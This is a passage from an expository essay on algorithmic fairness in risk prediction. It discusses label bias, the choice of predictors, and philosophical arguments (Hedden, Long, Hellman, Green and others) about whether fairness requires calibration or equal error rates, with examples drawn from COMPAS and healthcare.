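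Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived exact conditions for demographic parity that also cover people missing from the data. They showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient, and extended the result to errors that are more common for some people than others.

### When more information makes scores worse

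Label bias also weakens Corbett-Davies and Goel's earlier case for using all available data. They had warned that ignoring information can lead to discrimination, as in redlining. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that additional information can make predictions worse. In its example, two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. That person probably committed fewer offences, so they may be less likely to offend again. But they are more likely to be arrested again, so a model trained on arrests will give them a higher score if it takes neighbourhood into account.

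Their theorem compares a model that predicts a recorded outcome from features X with one that also uses an additional feature Z. Let C be the prediction that uses both. When judged by the true outcome Y, adding Z changes the mean squared error by

average of Var(C | X) − 2 × average of Cov(C, Y | X)

The variance measures how much Z changes the predictions for people who are alike in X, and the covariance measures whether those changes are in the right direction. Adding Z reduces the error only if the average covariance is more than half the average variance. The two are equal when the record is accurate or differs from the truth only by independent random noise, so in those cases adding Z never increases the error.

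In the example of two groups of 1,000, Z is group membership. It changes the scores but is unrelated to offending among people with the same features, so the covariance is zero. Including group membership doubles the average squared distance between the scores and the true risks, from 0.005 to 0.01.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested the idea on 25,918 felony arrests in an American county. Since they could not observe offending, they simulated it under different assumptions. If people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others with the same age and arrest record, leaving out whether the arrest occurred in such an area improved predictions of offending. If they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend, including the area was better. The choice of predictors therefore depends on an assumption about crime that can't be tested with arrest data.

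Medical data allowed a more direct test, because the records included both spending and illness. Hospitals often use predicted spending to select patients for extra care, but Black patients tend to cost less than equally sick White patients because they have less access to treatment. The researchers trained two models to predict spending. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic information. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more Black patients. The earlier hospital simulation by Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues measured success by high costs, so its results may not hold for medical need.

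Leaving out predictors is a second-best remedy, because a hospital with good records of illness can train a model to predict illness directly. If it has only spending records, it needs some reason to believe that each predictor it uses is related to medical need and not just to spending.

### Evidence from outside the records

Records alone can't show which worldview is correct. In the example, group A's records would look the same if 20% of its members offended and police caught half of them, or if 10% offended and police caught them all. But if police catch the same share of offenders among the riskier and less risky members of group A, that share must be at least 30%, because 30% of the riskier members have an arrest and at most all of them offended. The true base rate is then between 10% and 33%, and a larger sample of arrests would not narrow this range.

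Surveys can help estimate how much offending goes unrecorded. If 10% of group A have a recorded offence and a reliable survey showed that 20% offend, police would be catching half of the group's offenders. Victim surveys can include unreported crimes, but they depend on what victims noticed about the offender and miss crimes without a direct victim, such as drug dealing. Surveys that ask people about their own behaviour can cover drug use and drink-driving, if people answer honestly. Both kinds of survey estimate rates for groups, and Zilka and colleagues consider it essentially impossible to estimate an individual's unrecorded offending. Anyone who corrects individual scores with survey data must therefore either assume that police are equally likely to catch every offender in a group or find out how that likelihood varies.

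Audits sometimes measure behaviour more directly. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite a study that measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped. They suggest that organisations that cannot measure the true outcome for everyone should measure it for a sample, which they can use to choose predictors even if it is too small to train a model.

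This evidence is relevant to WAE only as a factual claim. It can't settle whether a court should disregard a real difference between groups. Friedler and colleagues note that people may also adopt a worldview as a strategic choice.

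## Whether fairness requires the criteria that conflict

In 2019, Idaho legislators considered a bill, H.B. 118, that would have required pretrial risk assessment tools to have equal error rates across groups, but that requirement did not become law. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues cite the bill as evidence that formal fairness criteria have attracted attention outside universities. Broward County could have met such a requirement by randomly changing some defendants' COMPAS flags, as in the lottery described earlier. Whether this would have made the courts fairer depends on whether fairness requires equal error rates.

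An impossibility theorem shows only that certain criteria cannot all be met at once. If fairness requires all of them, every imperfect tool is unfair whenever base rates differ between groups. But a tool that violates one of them can still be fair if fairness does not require that criterion.

### Coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden tests the criteria by looking for a clearly fair predictor that violates them. Real predictions about people are too controversial for this purpose, so Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, imagines a population in which everyone receives a coin at random. Each coin is labeled with its true chance of landing heads, which varies from coin to coin. Each person is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the coin as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No predictor could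 be more accurate, and this one ignores the rooms.

Suppose that room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal. These are the results:

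| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Correct among predictions of heads | 75% | 60% |
| Correct among predictions of tails | 88% | 60% |
| Overall error rate | 20% | 40% |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |

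Each row violates a criterion that someone has proposed. Two more criteria, which compare ratios, are also violated. The false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 3 in room A and 1 in room B, and the number of predicted heads divided by the number of actual heads is 1.2 in room A and 1 in room B. Of the eleven criteria that Hedden considers, only probability calibration holds, because a coin labelled 0.75 has a 75% chance of landing heads in any room. The other ten fail because of infra-marginality, since room A has the clear cases and room B has the close ones. Hedden concludes that none of these ten is necessary for fairness.

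Hedden's conclusion concerns only whether a predictor is unfair to individuals because of their group, and he accepts that violating a criterion may be evidence of such unfairness. He also admits that rooms are unlike races, since nobody has been oppressed because of their room and rooms do not affect how coins land. But one counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. One objection is that the predictor is harmless only because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that one could attach payoffs to the predictions and still treat nobody worse because of their room.

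Critics could use the random assignment of rooms to defend equal error rates. If 40 people are split at random into two rooms of 20, the chance of exactly this arrangement is about one in 138 billion. The expected error rates before the split are the same in both rooms, so critics could say that fairness requires only this equality, which the predictor satisfies. Hedden can answer that the predictor would be just as fair if a host had seen the labels and sorted people into rooms on purpose.

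A variation on the example raises a harder problem because it casts doubt on whether fairness requires even calibration. Suppose the labels have worn off, and people know only that half of the coins have a bias of 0.8 and half a bias of 0.2. The best available score is 0.5 for everyone. If all the 0.8 coins happen to be in room A, people with a score of 0.5 get heads 80% of the time in room A and 20% in room B. Judged by the true biases, the scores are miscalibrated, yet they seem as fair as before.

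Hedden could avoid this result by judging calibration relative to the available information. Nobody can tell the coins apart, so as far as anyone knows, everyone has a 50% chance of heads, and calibration holds. Calibration then requires not ignoring what one could know about a group. COMPAS violates this requirement because it ignores sex.

### Predictions from other people's data

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, argue that the example differs from real predictions in a morally important way. One can discover a coin's bias by throwing it many times, but a court cannot repeatedly release the same defendant to see what happens, so it must rely on data about other people. In a summary with the same title, Hertweck (2023) says that she and her co-authors accept the coin argument but dispute its relevance to machine learning.

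Viganò and colleagues compare two ways of pricing car insurance. An insurer could train a model only on a customer's own driving history, or on the records of many drivers, some of whom resemble her in age and sex. With the second model, the insurer might charge her more because other people crashed. Viganò and colleagues consider this wrong unless something outweighs it, because it fails to treat her as an individual. Other considerations often do outweigh it. For example, an emergency doctor should use group statistics if they improve a patient's chance of survival.

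They then suggest that good results may not be enough to justify such a prediction, because fairness may also require that the harm from mistakes be proportionate across groups. Equalized odds might be the right test of that, but they claim only that the coin example cannot rule out that possibility.

But Hedden's 2021 paper also has an example that uses real people and any behaviour, such as defaulting on a loan, instead of coin flips. A predictor gives each person a score that matches their probability of that behaviour, and the people are randomly assigned to two rooms. The same ten criteria can fail, yet the predictor is not unfair to anyone because of their room. Viganò and colleagues do not discuss this example. A bank could have trained the predictor on other people's data, but if that wrongs borrowers, it wrongs them in both rooms, and equalizing the rooms' error rates would not correct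 it.

Viganò and colleagues could reply that proportionate harm matters for races but not for rooms. That is plausible, since mistakes may do more damage to a group that is already disadvantaged. But proportionate harm would then matter because of the group's circumstances, not the source of the data, and that would be a reason to look at the actual damage. Hedden points out that whether a given violation harms a group depends on how people use the predictions.

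The Prindle Institute (2026) raises a related worry in an essay about free will. It asks in what sense a court has treated a defendant as free when it denies him bail because an algorithm gives him a 75% chance of fleeing. The same question applies to a judge who arrives at 75% from experience. If the objection succeeds, it counts against any detention based on predictions, and equal error rates would not answer it.

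### Unequal error rates as a wrong or a warning

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues against equal false positive rates as a criterion of fairness. Any decision made under uncertainty exposes people to the risk of a mistake. Long thinks a procedure is fair if it gives those people's interests the right weight, which the decision threshold expresses.

In his example, the organizer of a caving trip wants to exclude people over six feet tall, for whom the trip is dangerous, but knows only each person's stride length. A stride of 160 means an 80% chance of being too tall, for men and women alike, and the organizer excludes everyone with a stride at least that long. This excludes 40 of the 80 men and 20 of the 100 women who could safely have gone. To equalize these rates, the organizer would need a lower cut-off for women, and would then exclude some women while taking men who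 are just as likely to be too tall.

Once he knows his stride, a man who is short enough for the cave is in the same position as a woman with the same stride. One might object that he still faces a 50% risk of exclusion, against 20% for a woman, but those are his chances only if he knows nothing about himself except his sex and that he is short enough.

Long also imagines officials who use COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equal false positive rates would again require a higher threshold for black defendants than for white ones, which would now deprive black defendants of a benefit. Equal false negative rates would also require a relatively higher threshold for black defendants, because COMPAS misses a smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones. It is hard to see equal error rates as a protection for a group if they require the same adjustment whether a flag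 helps or hurts.

Long overstates one step when he says that, with a calibrated score and a single threshold, the group with the higher base rate will always have the higher false positive rate. The earlier example of infra-marginality becomes a counterexample if everyone in group B has a risk of 35% instead of 30%. Group B then has the higher base rate but still no false positives at a threshold of 40%. His main argument still holds, because the false positive rates differ even though both groups are held to the same standard.

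The law professor Deborah Hellman takes an intermediate position in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020). She argues that Northpointe's measure concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness usually concerns what the judge should do. She prefers to compare groups by their ratio of false positives to false negatives. For COMPAS, the false positive rate divided by the false negative rate is 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. In her view, a gap like this is a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is compounding an earlier injustice, but is not itself unfair.

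The ratios can differ without any injustice, as they did in the coin example, where they were 3 and 1. They also differ in the earlier example of two groups of 100 defendants with base rates of 40% and 20%. The ratios there are 0.67 and 0.25, even though the tool has the same predictive value and false negative rate in both groups. Base rates nearly always differ between real groups, so an auditor who treats every gap as suspicious will suspect nearly every tool. The comparison is more useful if the auditor can first estimate how large a gap the groups' risks would produce on their own, but that estimate requires reliable outcome data.

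American employment law also requires employers to justify disparities. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required a high school diploma for promotion. The Supreme Court found the rule illegal, regardless of the company's motive, because it excluded most black employees and had little to do with job performance. If the diploma had been necessary for the work, the same disparity would have been lawful.

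Hellman's preferred remedy is better prediction. For instance, a tool could use race to decide when to consider unstable housing. She argues that American law permits more such uses of race than developers assume, because not every use of race counts as treating people differently on the basis of race.

She separates belief from action, which puts her at odds with Hedden and Long, who both defend calibration. The separation seems too sharp, because if a judge wrongly believes that COMPAS scores mean the same for women as for men, the mistake leads directly to unequal treatment. Still, a judge who knows about the difference can correct for it, which suggests that the unfairness lies in the decision rather than the score. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen also doubts that fairness requires calibration. He argues that in ordinary hiring, people do not think a lack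 of calibration is enough to show unfair bias.

### Revising the criteria

One can also remove the conflict by changing a criterion rather than rejecting it. Beigang (2023) does this in *Causal models and algorithmic fairness* by using *matching*, a statistical method that compares people from different groups who are alike in other respects. He applies equalized odds and predictive parity to the matched people instead of the whole groups.

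In both groups of an invented example, 60% of people with a criminal record reoffend and 20% of people without one do. A tool flags everyone with a record. Group A has 60 people with a record and 40 without, and group B has 20 with and 80 without. Matching keeps 20 people with a record and 40 without from each group.

| | Group A, everyone | Group B, everyone | Either group, matched |
|---|---|---|---|
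| Base rate | 44% | 28% | 33% |
| Positive predictive value | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 43% | 11% | 20% |
| False negative rate | 18% | 57% | 40% |

The conflict disappears because matching has made the base rates equal. Matching would not have made them equal if people with the same record reoffended more often in one group than in the other.

Matching also excludes 40 members of group A who have a criminal record, including 16 whom the tool wrongly flags. Excluding them is reasonable if a criminal record is a fair basis for a prediction. But if police record more of group A's offences, a criminal record is not a fair basis, and the matched comparison hides that unfairness. Choosing what to match on therefore involves much of the moral judgement that the criterion was supposed to supply.

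Honenberger, Ola and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Matching on Evaluation of Accuracy, Fairness, and Fairness Impossibility*, drew 1,000 pairs from the COMPAS data, each made up of one black and one white defendant with the same sex, age, number of prior convictions and charge. The racial gap in false positive rates was 8 points in the matched data, compared with 22 in the full data, and the gap in predictive values was 3 points, compared with 5. Among people charged with battery, looser matching reduced the gap in false positive rates from 16 points to 11.

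The conflict shrank but did not disappear. Part of the reduction may come from studying different people, since 51% of the defendants in the closely matched pairs had no prior convictions, compared with 29% in the full data. The method also used some defendants' records up to seven times.

Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, weaken calibration instead. Every calibrated score satisfies their criterion, Spanning, but an imperfect score can satisfy both Spanning and equalized odds even when base rates differ. Replacing calibration with Spanning resolves the moral conflict only if calibration is stricter than fairness requires. If Hedden is right that a score should be equally good evidence about everyone, it matters whether Spanning guarantees this.

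### Consequences and stated values

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the popular fairness criteria are poor ways to detect discrimination and poor goals for designers. If they are right, the theorems mainly show that flawed criteria conflict with one another, which matters little. In 2018 they recommended treating people with similar risks similarly, using the most accurate risk estimates available. This is itself a fairness principle, though it concerns individuals rather than groups.

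The 2023 version of their paper puts more weight on consequences. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues argue that an algorithm encodes a policy choice, and that designers should judge it by its effects where it is used. This can conflict with treating people of similar risk similarly, as when lending more readily to one group has long-term benefits. The 2018 paper allows for such exceptions, so its principle is best understood as a useful default.

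Consequentialists still have to decide which consequences matter. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, criticizes most definitions of bias for reflecting the interests of decision-makers, because they define bias as a departure from maximum profit. He wants researchers to study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare between and within groups. A bank with one profit-maximizing threshold might be unbiased by the usual definition and still increase racial inequality. Two consequentialists could disagree about that bank as strongly as ProPublica and Northpointe disagreed about COMPAS, but they would be arguing about its effects on people's lives rather than which ratio to equalize.

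Friedler and colleagues are more willing to accept that the criteria express real values. In the 2021 version of their paper, they describe the mathematical conflicts as a formal statement of philosophical differences. They want designers to state their assumptions, document how they collected their data, and leave value judgements to experts in the field and the people the decisions affect.

This fits the conflict between WYSIWYG and WAE, but it explains less about the COMPAS dispute. Under Friedler and colleagues' own classification, calibration and equal error rates both assume that recorded outcomes are correct, so ProPublica and Northpointe could have shared a worldview and still disagreed. Openness is also only a partial remedy. A legislature that declares a preference for equal false positive rates makes its assumption easier to criticize, but it still has to answer Long's examples.

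### Changing the institutions

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the impossibility comes from looking only at the moment of decision. A court that asks only how to sort defendants into high and low risk has already accepted both the inequalities that produced their records and the penalties that follow from a high-risk label. Green proposes changing the institutions around the decision instead.

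Whether a reform avoids the conflict depends on what it changes. *Algorithmic Fairness and Feasibility*, by Erman, Furendal and Möller, describes unequal base rates and imperfect prediction as background conditions of the impossibility results (*On Feasibility and Algorithmic Fairness*, published in 2025, is a reply). A reform that equalized base rates, for example by reducing poverty, would remove one of these conditions, and the criteria could then be met at the same time. But this might take decades, and any court that used a risk tool in the meantime would still face the conflict.

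Other reforms leave the conflict in place but make it matter less. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 45% of harmless people in one group and 23% in another, and a flag means 20 days in jail. Harmless people then spend an average of 9 days in jail in the first group and 4.6 in the second. If a flag instead meant a one-hour meeting with a supervisor, the gap would fall from 4.4 days in jail to about 13 minutes of meetings, though the error rates would be just as unequal. In this case Green's approach changes the question from how to distribute mistakes to why they do so much harm, and the theorem still holds.

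Hedden reaches a similar practical conclusion, although he defends the fairness of prediction itself. He compares the problem to congestion charges, which reduce traffic but take a larger share of poor drivers' incomes. He thinks a city would do better to charge everyone and cut income tax for low earners than to exempt poor drivers, because each policy can serve one aim. Similarly, a government could keep an accurate risk tool and address inequality through criminal justice reform, reparations or taxes.

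This assumes that someone has the power to do both. A company that sells risk scores cannot change the tax system, and a county court cannot pay reparations. Hedden accepts that where better remedies are politically impossible, the harm a fair algorithm does may be a good reason to modify it or stop using it.
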